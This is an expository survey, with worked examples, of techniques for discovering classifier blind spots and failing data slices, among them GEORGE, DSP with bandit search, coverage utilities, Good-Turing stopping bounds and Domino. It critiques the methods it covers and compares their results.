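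In one test, a network learned to tell only whether a handwritten digit was below five, from data with 95% of the eights removed, which left eights as 1.2% of their class. In 80% of runs, GEORGE produced a cluster that contained at least 74% of the eights and in which at least 54% of the images were eights. It often also separated out a small cluster of sevens written with a crossbar, a style the dataset did not label. The network's accuracy on these sevens was below 90%.

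The most useful result came from a network trained to separate benign from malignant skin lesions. In 48% of the benign images, a brightly coloured patch made the image easy to classify. GEORGE separated images with and without patches almost perfectly. In 70% of runs it also split the benign images without patches, producing one cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for benign lesions without a patch and 0.875 for the subset of these that had needed a biopsy. Its representation therefore reflected which lesions doctors had found difficult, although the training labels didn't include this information.

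The results on Waterbirds and CelebA are much weaker. The best cluster for blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster, compared with 6% of all blond people. For water birds on land, the corresponding figures were 91% and 19%. On these two datasets, GEORGE used a single coordinate, which measures how far an image lies towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering on it essentially picks out the images the network got wrong or nearly wrong. These two cases therefore provide little evidence about whether the subgroups form clusters of their own.

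Even rough clusters can reveal that a network does badly on some subgroup, though they may understate how badly. On Waterbirds, the network's accuracy was 97.3% overall and 76.8% on its worst cluster, while its true worst-group accuracy was 63.3%. GEORGE's final step trains a new network to do as well as possible on the worst cluster. This raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. On the skin lesions it brought no real improvement, and neither did training with the true patch labels. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that those lesions are inherently harder to classify, which would mean that a network can separate a subgroup clearly and still do badly on it for reasons that reweighting the data can't change.

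### What training can erase

Training also tends to erase such distinctions. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern they named neural collapse. If training continues after a network already classifies all its training examples correctly, the last-layer representations of each class converge towards the class average. In the limit, a black dog and a white dog from the training set would have the same representation, and no clustering method could separate them.

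In practice the collapse is often incomplete. GEORGE's clusters of eights and biopsied lesions came from training examples, and full collapse would have given all the training examples in a class the same representation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their networks on stacked images for 500 passes through the data and could still recover the sevens and nines. But collapse is a reason to expect very long training to make subgroups harder to see, especially when the differences between them don't help predict the label.

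Other distinctions are missing from the representation. Sohoni and colleagues compared two small networks on the digit task. One was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole image, and its representation showed clear clusters for the individual digits. The other connected every pixel to every unit and separated the digits much less. If a network maps white dogs and white cats to the same representation, the no-free-lunch argument applies in full, and no method that uses only that representation can tell them apart.

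These effects are one reason to search held-out data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason. Deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so few errors remain there, and those few reveal little about how the network handles new inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that retraining the last layer worked significantly better with held-out data than with the original training data. However, a held-out set drawn from a skewed collection may contain few members of the blind spot.

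### Which space to search

Methods for finding blind spots can use the classifier's own representation or a different one, and the choice determines which inputs count as similar. Of the six methods that Plumb and colleagues list, GEORGE and two others use the classifier's own. Another, Domino, uses CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with their captions.

The classifier's own representation places inputs close together when the classifier treats them alike. This helps in finding errors with a common cause, but it can also group inputs that a person would want to keep apart, because the classifier does not use the difference between them. In CLIP's space, images are close if similar captions would fit them. This can preserve a distinction that the classifier dropped, and it allows a method to describe each group in words. But CLIP may separate images by properties unrelated to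 the classifier's errors, or miss details that captions seldom include. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume access only to a classifier's labels and scores, in which case an outside set of features is the only option. They caution that the classifier may still use different logic for inputs with similar features and scores.

Sohoni and colleagues compared the two approaches, using BiT, a network trained on a very large number of images, as the outside source. With BiT, blond men in CelebA made up at least 93% of the best cluster instead of 14%, although that cluster contained 68% of all blond men instead of 88%. Worst-group accuracy after retraining rose to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% reached with the true group labels. On the other three datasets, BiT did worse than the classifier's own representation, and the eights never formed their own cluster. A plausible explanation is that gender is more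 prominent in a general collection of photographs than the identity of a handwritten digit.

Choosing the right space in advance is hard. GEORGE picks its settings with the silhouette score, a common measure of how tight and well separated clusters are. BiT's clusters scored lower even on CelebA, where they were far better, so the score would have led to the wrong choice. Sohoni and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with subgroup labels instead, but that requires knowing some of the subgroups.

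Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to outside models because explanations drawn from them have no direct link to how the classifier reached its answer and may carry those models' biases. They work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Two images are close if the model is similarly sure of the same concepts. The method keeps the concepts that seem most responsible for errors and clusters the misclassified held-out images by their concept logits. Each cluster comes with concepts that describe it. But the search can't detect a property missing from the list of concepts, and it doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier.

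Konforti and colleagues also argue that systematic errors in such a model must originate in mistaken concept predictions. The white dog is a counterexample, because a model could correctly predict "white" and "dog-shaped" and still predict "cat" if its rule for getting from concepts to classes is wrong. Their method of choosing concepts could work poorly in such a case. It sets each concept to absent and then to present, measures how much the final prediction changes each time, and weights the two results by the probability the model gave to each value. If the model gives "white" a probability near one, almost all the weight falls on the setting that changes nothing, and colour gets a score near zero.

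### Straight lines and neighbour graphs

There is more than one way to measure closeness in the chosen space. The simplest is straight-line distance, but it can be misleading when a group forms a long curve. For example, in a series of photographs of a head turning from left to right, each picture is close to the next, but the first and last may be far apart. Measured by its overall spread, such as its variance, the series would look like a loose group.

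A neighbour graph follows the curve. It links each input to its k nearest neighbours, where k is a fixed number, so that one can get from the first photograph to the last in short steps. Yu and colleagues build such a graph from CLIP representations and define a group's "manifold compactness" as

(number of links that start and end inside the group) / (number of members).

They tested this on groups in CelebA, reasoning that a narrower description should give a more coherent group. Measured by variance, the narrower group was sometimes more spread out, with 39.6 for blond men compared with 36.2 for blond people. Compactness, however, rose every time they narrowed the description. With samples of 150 images from each group, it was 0.07 for the whole collection, 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women. The two measures differed in the same way on chest X-rays.

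This is good evidence that compactness tracks human descriptions better than variance does, but the test is fairly easy to pass. In samples of this size, a random half of a group would be about as compact as the whole group, so a rise in compactness shows only that images with the shared property are neighbours more often than chance would predict. The graph also depends on CLIP's representation space, because straight-line distances in that space determine which images are neighbours.

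The measure also understates how compact very small groups are. If a collection contains five white dogs and k is 10, each white dog can link to at most four others, and its other six links must go to other animals. The group's compactness therefore can't exceed 4, even if the photographs are almost identical, while a large group's can reach 10. When Yu and colleagues compare methods, they avoid this problem by giving all the groups the same size, but someone searching for a blind spot of unknown size can't set the size correctly in advance.

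## How can a few labels be spent where the failures are?

A group of similar inputs is only a candidate blind spot until someone checks the true labels of some of its members. Getting labels takes time and money, so a tester has to choose carefully which inputs to label. Lakkaraju and colleagues considered settings such as hospitals and courts, where the people who use a classifier often can't inspect its training data or inner workings. The researchers therefore treat the classifier as a black box and use only its predicted labels and confidence scores. They also have a pool of unlabelled inputs and an oracle, a source of true labels (usually a person) that they can ask a limited number of times.

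The tester first picks a critical class, where false positives are especially harmful. The pool then contains only inputs that the classifier assigned to this class with a score above 0.65. If the critical class is "cat", the pool consists of photographs that the classifier confidently classified as cats, and the failures are the ones that show dogs.

Each question to the oracle has a utility:

(1 if the prediction was wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × (cost of the label).

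Lakkaraju and colleagues set γ, the weight on labeling cost, to 0.2. Every photograph had a labeling cost of 1, so finding an error had a utility of 0.8 and confirming a correct prediction had a utility of −0.2. For texts, the cost rose with length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. Their method aims for the highest total utility from a fixed number of labels. It first divides the pool into partitions, then chooses which partition to draw from before each label.

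### Descriptive Space Partitioning

The first step, Descriptive Space Partitioning (DSP), sorts inputs into groups that each have a readable description. It starts from a list of candidate patterns, which are sets of conditions on the features, such as "contains the word 'best' and does not contain the word 'bad'". A pattern covers every input that meets all its conditions. The standard Apriori algorithm can produce the list by finding patterns that are common in the pool. It builds long patterns from short ones and drops any that fall below a minimum frequency, since adding a condition cannot increase the number of matches. A blind spot rarer than that minimum therefore gets no pattern of its own.

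DSP gives each pattern a weight made up of five terms:

1. g₁ is the total distance between the features of the covered inputs and their average, or centroid.
2. g₂ is the total distance between the features of the covered inputs and the centroids of all the other patterns.
3. g₃ is the same as g₁, but for confidence scores.
4. g₄ is the same as g₂, but for confidence scores.
5. g₅ is the number of conditions in the pattern.

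The weight is λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅, where the λs set the importance of each term. A pattern has a low weight if its description is short and its members are similar to each other but different from the members of other patterns. The weight depends on scores as well as features because a classifier has probably used similar logic on two inputs if they are similar in both.

DSP then looks for the set of patterns with the lowest total weight that covers every input in the pool at least once. This is the weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. DSP therefore uses a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the pattern that covers the most new inputs per unit of weight until every input is covered.

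Suppose the pool has eight white animals and two brown ones. The pattern "white" covers eight animals but has a weight of 16, because its members vary a lot. "White with floppy ears" covers four with a weight of 4, "white with pointed ears" covers four with a weight of 5, and "brown" covers two with a weight of 4. The greedy method first picks "white with floppy ears", which covers one new animal per unit of weight, compared with 0.5 for "white". It then picks "white with pointed ears" (0.8) and then "brown". The total weight is 13, compared with 20 for "white" and "brown" together. The white dogs and white cats are mostly in separate partitions, although DSP used no labels. If an input matches several chosen patterns, DSP assigns it to the one with the nearest centroid.

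For weighted set cover, the greedy method's total weight is at most about ln N times the lowest possible, where N is the number of inputs. For a pool of 1,000, that is a factor of about 7. This guarantee is of limited use because it bounds the total weight, not the number of errors that a search will find. The standard proof also assumes positive weights, and the two subtracted terms can make a weight negative unless λ₂ and λ₄ are small.

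The choice of the λs raises a similar doubt. Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the confident critical-class inputs and looked for the values that gave the lowest total weight. But raising λ₂ or λ₄ always lowers the total, so this criterion only makes sense if those two values have an upper limit. DSP therefore has to be judged by how it performed in tests.

### Did the partitions concentrate the errors?

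The tests used four datasets, each with a known source of bias.

| Data | Critical class | How the training data were biased |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences giving opinions on films | Positive | Random removal of subgroups of negative sentences |
| 10,000 subjective and objective sentences about films | Objective | Removal of subgroups in the same way |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive | Training on electronics, testing on books |
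| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Cat | Only black dogs, and only cats that were not black |

Choosing between partitions helps only if the errors are concentrated in some of them, so Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the entropy of the errors across partitions. If pᵢ is the share of all errors that fall in partition i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when one partition contains all the errors and 2 when four partitions contain a quarter each.

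On all four datasets, DSP's entropy was about 32% to 37% lower than that of a baseline that randomly shuffled the inputs among the partitions, keeping the number and sizes of the partitions the same. For example, 16 partitions with equal numbers of errors have an entropy of 4. A 35% reduction brings this to 2.6, the same as if about six partitions shared all the errors equally. The errors were clearly concentrated, but a tester would still have had to search several partitions to find most of them.

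DSP also had lower entropy than k-means, a clustering method that assigns each input to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its members. This held whether k-means used features, scores, or first scores and then features. This comparison is weaker evidence than the shuffling test because entropy also falls when one partition is very large, and only the shuffling test controls for partition size.

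### Choosing the next partition

The tester doesn't know which partitions hold the errors, and every label spent on finding out is a label not spent on a partition that has already yielded some. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their algorithm Bandit for Unknown Unknowns (UUB). It draws one input at random from each partition. After that, it always draws from the partition with the highest value of

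average utility so far + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of draws from partition i and n is the total over all partitions. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and the sum is called an upper confidence bound. The bonus shrinks as a partition gets more draws and grows slowly while the draws go elsewhere.

Suppose a tester has found six errors in ten photographs from partition A and none in two from partition B. Leaving aside a discount that UUB also applies, A has an average utility of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.70, which total 1.10. B has an average utility of −0.2 and a bonus of 1.58, which total 1.38. The next draw comes from B because its total is higher, even though it has produced no errors. If the classifier got that photograph right too, B's total falls to 1.11 and A's rises to 1.12, so the search returns to A.

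The discount is there because partitions run out. Every error found leaves one fewer in the partition, so an early result may no longer describe what remains. UUB gives each past result the weight

(inputs left in the partition now) / (inputs left just after that result).

Suppose a partition has 10 inputs, and the tester had drawn 2 of them at the earlier time and has drawn 5 by now. The number left has fallen from 8 to 5, so the earlier result has a weight of 5/8. This follows the paper's equation. The paper's prose inverts the ratio, but 8/5 would make old results count for more than new ones, when the purpose is to make them count for less. If nobody has drawn from the partition in the meantime, the weight stays at 1. In the bandit formula, the discounted weights replace the plain counts.

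The reasoning behind this discount seems doubtful. In the partition of 10, the first five results have weights of 5/9, 5/8, 5/7, 5/6 and 1. The weighted error rate is 32% if only the first two are errors and 49% if only the last two are. But the tester draws at random, so the order of the results gives no information about the remaining inputs, and the best estimate is the same in both cases. Any benefit from the discount probably comes from how it changes the amount of exploration.

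### How well did the bandit search?

Lakkaraju and colleagues let the search label 20% of the pool and averaged its results over 100 runs. They measured cumulative regret, the amount by which total utility falls short of the total expected from always choosing the partition with the highest expected utility. All the bandit algorithms received the same DSP partitions.

UUB had the lowest regret on the photographs and on both sets of film sentences. On the Amazon reviews, a standard method called discounted UCB did slightly better. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past result by a constant at each step, whether or not the partition has changed, and the version that beat UUB used 0.5. After ten steps without a draw from a partition, the last result there has a weight of about 1/1,000. Under the printed formula, the partition's bonus is then above 30, while no utility can exceed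 1, so with more than a handful of partitions the method visits them almost in rotation. If the experiment followed the formula, taking the partitions nearly in turn worked at least as well on the Amazon reviews as learning from the results.

The Amazon reviews were also the only dataset in which the researchers had not removed chosen subgroups from the training data. Removing a subgroup leaves the kind of gap that a partition can isolate, so the other three tests favoured the method. One exception with a small margin isn't enough to show that the bandit fails on natural shifts, but most of the evidence for it comes from gaps the researchers created.

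In a test of the whole procedure, UUB also had lower regret than random sampling, checking the lowest-scoring inputs in the pool, and two methods that picked the inputs farthest from the training data. The last comparison is the most impressive because those two methods used training data that UUB did not have. But the 20% budget was generous. It amounts to 1,000 labels in a pool of 5,000 inputs, so these results are little evidence of how well UUB works with only 50 labels.

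Researchers still apply bandits to clusters of errors, but *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit to choose known failures for retraining rather than to find new ones.

### Finding the same failure repeatedly

UUB assigns the same utility to the twentieth white chihuahua as to the first. Bansal and Weld object that the search therefore keeps returning to the area around its first finds. When they looked at the first five errors the best bandit policy found in the cat and dog photographs, most were tabby cats near a cage, which would have taught a tester about one type of failure. Lakkaraju and colleagues had themselves suggested an extension that assigns less utility to further examples of a known type.

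Bansal and Weld's alternative is a coverage utility, which depends on how much of the pool the discovered errors help to explain:

sum over all inputs x in the pool of (confidence in x) × (similarity of x to the nearest discovered error).

Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. Suppose a pool contains two blind spots, one with six photographs and one with four. All the scores are 0.9, and two different photographs have a similarity of 0.8 if they are in the same blind spot and 0 if they are not. The first error found in the larger blind spot adds 0.9 × (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 4.5. A second error there adds only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, because the first already covers the other photographs in that blind spot with a similarity of 0.8. The first error found in the smaller blind spot adds 3.06. UUB's utility would be the same for all three errors.

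The coverage utility has diminishing returns, meaning that an input never adds more to a large set of discoveries than to a smaller set contained in it. For utilities of this type that never decrease, a greedy search that knew where all the errors were would reach at least 63% of the best possible value. A real search doesn't know this and has no such guarantee. Bansal and Weld's search multiplies the gain from each input by an estimate of the chance that it is an error, and picks the highest product. It keeps one estimate for each cluster and updates it with the formula

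(λ × initial estimate + errors found) / (λ + labels requested).

If λ is 5 and the initial estimate is 0.2, three errors in five labels raise the estimate to 0.4.

On the coverage utility, this search outperformed UUB by 24% on the subjective and objective sentences, 43% on the film opinions, 42% on the Amazon reviews and 46% on the photographs. It averaged 60.9% of the utility achieved by the greedy search with complete information.

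Bansal and Weld scored both methods on a utility that UUB was not designed to maximise, as they acknowledge, so these gains don't show that UUB is worse at its own task. They also had to rebuild the datasets, because the original code and data were not public. In their photographs, the missing group was black cats and the critical class was "dog". They clustered with k-means instead of DSP, so the experiment doesn't test the original partitions. They did help UUB by letting it pick the input with the highest expected coverage gain within each chosen cluster, which worked better for it than a random draw. Their argument for diversity doesn't depend on these numbers. A tester who wants to know what kinds of failure exist needs something like the coverage utility, while one who wants to correct as many wrong predictions as possible may prefer UUB's utility.

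Another difficulty with coverage is that it credits an error for every similar input in the pool, including inputs that the classifier gets right. If white dogs lie close to white cats in the chosen feature space, one misclassified white dog gets credit for many correctly classified white cats.

### Should the search look for errors or for overconfidence?

Maurer and Bennette found a related problem with the coverage utility, which rewards errors close to confident predictions even if the errors themselves are not confident. They reran the comparison on Bansal and Weld's datasets, using 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs and 100 labels for each. On all four datasets, checking the inputs with the lowest scores in the pool achieved a higher coverage utility than the search designed to maximise it. Bansal and Weld had found the opposite on all four. The two studies used different image networks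 and pool sizes but the same type of text classifier, so which method does better seems to depend on details that a tester would have no reason to think important.

Maurer and Bennette's broader objection is that some confident errors are to be expected. They propose a utility borrowed from facility location, the problem of placing warehouses so that customers are close to one. If c is the score of a discovered error, the utility is

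The score is the sum of ln(1 / (1 − c)) over the discovered errors, minus the average distance from an input in the pool to the nearest discovered error.

The first part gives 1.05 for an error with a score of 0.65 and 4.6 for one with a score of 0.99. The second part favors a more spread-out search.

This utility favours overconfident errors but does not entirely exclude ordinary ones. If the scores are accurate, labelling a point with a score of 0.65 has a 35% chance of adding 1.05 to the utility, or 0.37 on average, while labelling a point with a score of 0.99 adds 0.05 on average. If distance is ignored, the search would therefore begin with the low scores, where errors are expected. A group with scores of 0.99 becomes the better choice only once its real error rate exceeds about 8%, eight times the rate the scores imply.

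The search also works without a partition. After each label, it refits a logistic regression that predicts errors from the features and the score. To compare methods, Maurer and Bennette divided the number of errors found by the number expected from the scores. For example, 100 inputs with scores of 0.9 should contain about 10 errors, so finding 20 gives a ratio of 2. On the photographs, the median ratio for their search was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both UUB and checking the lowest scores. Their search also usually did best on the Amazon reviews. On the two sets of film sentences, where overconfidence was greatest just above the 0.65 threshold, all four methods performed about equally.

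The result on photographs suggests that finding errors doesn't require hard boundaries between groups. A model that predicts errors can use the same regularities as a partition. A partition adds a list of groups that a person can inspect and, with DSP, describe.

### Using people for more than labels

All these searches can find only failures already in the pool. Vandenhof and Law combined the bandit with the approach of Beat the Machine, in which people supplied the failures. Their method, Contradict the Machine, first learns short rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, such as a rule that a review is positive if it contains "best" and not "bad". A crowd worker then sees a text that satisfies the rule and reports an error if the classifier has mislabelled it. Otherwise, the worker tries to edit the text so that its true label changes but it still satisfies the rule,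 for example by changing "the best film of the year" to "the best cure for insomnia". A worker who can't do this rejects the text.

A bandit picks the next rule by Thompson sampling. It draws a success rate for each rule from a distribution based on that rule's results so far, then uses the rule with the highest draw. A rule with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and another trial.

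On three sets of texts, again with a cluster of examples removed from the training data, the method's total utility was 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than UUB's. A substantial share of the errors came from workers' edits, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven. A text that the classifier labels correctly adds no utility under UUB, but with this method a worker can still edit it into an error. Workers also write these edits to defeat a rule, so the edited texts may not resemble anything the classifier will receive in use.

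Choosing rules at random instead of with the bandit made no large difference, but showing workers no rule made the results much worse on two of the three datasets. The exception was a set of film reviews, for which the rules had a precision of only 60.7%. Together with the Amazon exception, these results suggest that giving workers good rules matters more than optimizing the order in which the rules are tried.

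Editing works well for text, but Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, point out that it is unrealistic to ask workers to create photographs. They also criticise searches by partition for missing errors spread thinly over many partitions. Their own method asks people to describe each test image, then looks for confident predictions where the images most similar by description differ from those most similar in the classifier's features. This should catch isolated errors, but it takes a lot of human work. Their experiments used five captions for each image, and captioning an image of a zebra in effect labels it.

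Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, run the cat and dog photographs through a network already trained on ImageNet and split the results into two clusters. They ask the oracle first about photographs whose cluster disagrees with the classifier's label, then retrain the network on the answers and repeat. This found more errors than UUB, the coverage search or checking the lowest scores. ImageNet contains many breeds of cat and dog, which helps explain the result, because the method was using a stronger classifier to check a weaker one. A tester who has a stronger classifier would often do better to replace the weak one. In the same experiment, the coverage search found about as many errors as checking the lowest scores. Bansal and Weld and Maurer and Bennette disagree on how those two methods compare, and this result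 differs from both of theirs.

Dong and colleagues also tested oracles that make mistakes, whereas most of this work assumes the oracle is always right. When the oracle gave the wrong answer 30% of the time, their method identified about 320 errors and the coverage search identified fewer than 200. When failures are rare, even a careful oracle can report as many false errors as real ones. Suppose 5% of the predictions in a pool are wrong and the oracle is also wrong 5% of the time. In 1,000 labels, it will confirm about 48 real errors and report about 48 false ones. Asking several people about each image reduces the mistakes, but the same budget then covers fewer images. When the same number of answers was spread over a third as many images, every method found fewer errors overall.

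### Asking which errors belong together

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a tester who already has the true labels. The tester uses a limited number of queries to ask the oracle whether examples belong to a particular slice, such as comments about women. The tester starts with a few examples whose membership is known, trains a second classifier to recognise the slice, and asks about the examples that will help that classifier most.

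The experiments used the Jigsaw collection of online comments, labelled by people as toxic or not toxic. The slice classifier worked from representations computed by the language model Llama 3.1 8B, or from features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a representation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Asking about the comments on which the slice classifier was least certain worked best. This is consistent with low-confidence checks being weak at finding unknown unknowns, because the uncertainty here is about whether a comment belongs to the slice, not whether it is toxic.

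On several slices, this was nearly as accurate as training on all the membership labels, while using only 2% to 10% of them. The best result was on a slice called "disagree", where a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels. A simpler classifier using the sparse features reached 83.0% with 1,000. Slices about identity, such as "female" and "christian", needed only a few hundred labels. The simpler classifier's accuracy on "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels, probably because the comments in those slices share few words.

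The saving in labels may be smaller than it appears, because the network that needed only 250 labels also required careful tuning, which normally uses additional labelled examples. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without the size of the slice, since a classifier that always answers "no" would be 80% accurate at identifying a slice that makes up a fifth of the data. More fundamentally, people had defined the slices beforehand, so the experiments show how few labels a tester needs to find more members of a known slice, but not how to discover a slice that nobody has thought of.

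### Deciding when to stop

A search with a fixed budget stops when the budget is spent, whether or not important blind spots remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If four kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 200 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 2%.

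A tester also needs to know how far to trust such an estimate. The probability that a test reveals a new kind of failure can only fall as testing goes on, because each new kind becomes a known one. If it were still 1% or more after 299 random tests, the chance of seeing nothing new in all of them would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. But this reasoning holds only if the tester chooses the number of tests in advance. A tester who keeps going until 299 tests in a row show nothing new has had many chances to be lucky. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. On records of coding agents, their bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

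The basic version needs tests drawn at random from the inputs the system will receive in use. Labels from UUB or a coverage search don't meet this condition, because those methods are designed to draw more from some parts of the pool than from others. An extension covers inputs the tester selects adaptively, but it requires knowing how the selection differs from real use. The bound also depends on how the tester decides whether two failures are of the same kind. Testing will take longer if white chihuahuas and white poodles count as separate failures than if both count as white dogs.

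## How does clustering find failing groups in data that are already labelled?

A tester with a labelled test set can see every error the classifier makes on it without asking an oracle. Sorting the errors into kinds is harder. If a classifier misclassifies 300 of 10,000 photographs, the tester can list all 300 without noticing that 80 of them show white dogs. Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups like this. A slice is a subset of the data, ideally one that a person can describe in words.

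Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a formal definition. The search starts from a trained classifier, which stays fixed, and a labelled dataset. It returns a set of slicing functions, each of which takes an input and its true label and gives 1 if the pair belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't. A slice is failing if

accuracy on the slice < accuracy on the other inputs − ε,

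where ε is a margin, which they set to 10 percentage points. The search succeeds if, for every failing slice, at least one of the returned groups consists largely of its members. People seldom have time to inspect every group, so the order also matters, and Plumb and colleagues define the output as a ranked list.

A slicing function needs the true label, so it can sort the test set but cannot directly sort unlabelled photographs. To find more white dogs among those photographs, someone first has to recognise what the members of the group have in common.

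### Three design choices

Plumb and colleagues compare slice discovery methods by which representation each uses, whether it reduces that representation to fewer coordinates, and what shape it allows a slice to take. Reducing the number of coordinates can help because it generally makes clustering easier. Shape matters because a method that returns only round regions, for example, will find just part of a blind spot that forms a long curve.

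The table shows the choices behind four methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino along with their definition. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) introduced Spotlight, and *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow. Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot.

| Method | Representation | Reduction | Shape of a slice |
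|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | The classifier's last hidden layer | None | A ball |
| Barlow | A separate network, trained to resist small changes to images | Keeps the 20 most informative features | A box with up to three thresholds |
| Domino | CLIP or a similar network for images and text | To 128 coordinates | A Gaussian cloud |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's last hidden layer | To two coordinates | A Gaussian cloud |

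A Gaussian cloud is densest at its centre and thins out with distance, possibly faster in some directions than in others.

### Plain clustering on ten photographs

Suppose a representation has a single coordinate that mostly reflects coat colour, and the test set contains ten photographs.

| Photographs | Positions | True label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four black dogs | 0, 1, 1, 2 | Dog | Dog |
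| Three white dogs | 7, 8, 9 | Dog | Cat |
| Three white cats | 8, 9, 10 | Cat | Cat |

With three clusters, k-means looks for the division with the smallest total squared distance between the photographs and their cluster averages. The best division keeps the black dogs together and splits the white animals into one group at 7, 8 and 8 and another at 9, 9 and 10. Its total is 2 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 3.33. Separating the white dogs from the white cats would give a larger total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

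The error rates of the three clusters are 0%, 67% and 33%. The tester can see that the classifier has trouble with white animals, but not that it fails on every white dog and no white cat. Plain clustering uses the labels only afterwards, to measure error rates, so the labels don't affect the cluster boundaries.

### Domino

Domino uses the labels and predictions during clustering. It first computes an embedding of each input, using CLIP for photographs. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on pairs of inputs and medical reports.

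It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if each input had been drawn from one of several hidden slices. Each slice has four parts:

1. a probability that an input belongs to it
2. a Gaussian cloud from which the embedding comes
3. a probability for each true label
4. a probability for each predicted label

The model assumes that, within a slice, the embedding, label and prediction are independent. Domino looks for the slices that maximise the log-likelihood,

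Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embedding i | slice j) × P(label i | slice j)^γ × P(prediction i | slice j)^γ.

It fits the slices with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating how likely each input is to belong to each slice and refitting the slices to those estimates. The weight γ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. If γ is 0, the method uses only the embedding, as in ordinary clustering. If γ is very large, the slices approach the cells of a table of true labels against predictions, where one cell might contain dogs classified as cats.

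A simplified version of this calculation works on the ten photographs. Suppose each photograph belongs wholly to one slice and every cloud has a standard deviation of 1. When two divisions have groups of the same sizes, the one with the higher likelihood is the one with the lower value of

½ × (total squared distance) + γ × (total surprise).

The surprise of a photograph is −ln(share of its group with the same label) − ln(share of its group with the same prediction), and a group's surprise is the sum over its photographs. In the k-means division, the group at 7, 8 and 8 contains two dogs and a cat, all with the prediction "cat", so its surprise is 2 × 0.41 + 1.10 = 1.91. The group at 9, 9 and 10 contains one dog and two cats and has the same surprise, so the division scores 1.67 + 3.82γ. Separating white dogs from white cats scores 3, with no surprise to add, because every group then has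 a single label and a single prediction.

The division with the lower score is preferred. When γ is 0, that is the k-means division, which scores 1.67 against 3 for the alternative. When γ is 1, the k-means division scores 5.49 and the alternative still scores 3, so the tester gets the alternative's three groups, with error rates of 0%, 100% and 0%. The preferred division changes when γ is about 0.35.

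The 100% error rate can be misleading, because a high γ can remove correctly classified photographs from a group. If we add an eleventh photograph, a white dog at position 8 that the classifier gets right, it joins the other white dogs at moderate values of γ, and the group's error rate is accurately reported as 75%. Once γ exceeds about 9, the best division puts this dog with the black dogs, even though the nearest is six units away, because they share its label and prediction. The white dogs' error rate then rises back to 100%, which overstates how badly the classifier does on white dogs. Liu and colleagues set γ to 10 for X-rays, but their embeddings have many more coordinates, so distance counts for more. The two values therefore aren't comparable, and a tester has no obvious way to choose γ in advance.

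γ favours slices with uniform labels and predictions, whether or not the predictions are correct, although Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it as balancing coherence against underperformance. A slice of correctly classified black dogs fits as well as a slice of misclassified white ones, so finding the failing slices requires comparing labels with predictions. If half the members of a slice are dogs and the classifier labels half the members as dogs, the independence assumption means the model describes the slice the same way whether every prediction is right or every one is wrong. A blind spot in which the classifier swaps two classes will therefore tend to appear as two slices.

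### How Domino describes a slice

Domino's last step describes each slice in words. It embeds a list of candidate phrases, which don't have to come with the images, in the same space as the images. It then averages the embeddings of the slice's members, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference.

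Subtracting the class average removes what the slice shares with the rest of its class. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, one for "dog" and one for "white". The average white dog is at (0.9, 0.8), the average dog at (0.9, 0.3), the phrase "dog" at (1, 0) and the phrase "white fur" at (0.1, 0.9). Without the subtraction, "dog" scores 0.90 and "white fur" 0.81, so Domino would describe the slice as "dog", which fits every image in the class. The subtraction leaves (0, 0.5), and "dog" then scores 0 and "white fur" 0.45.

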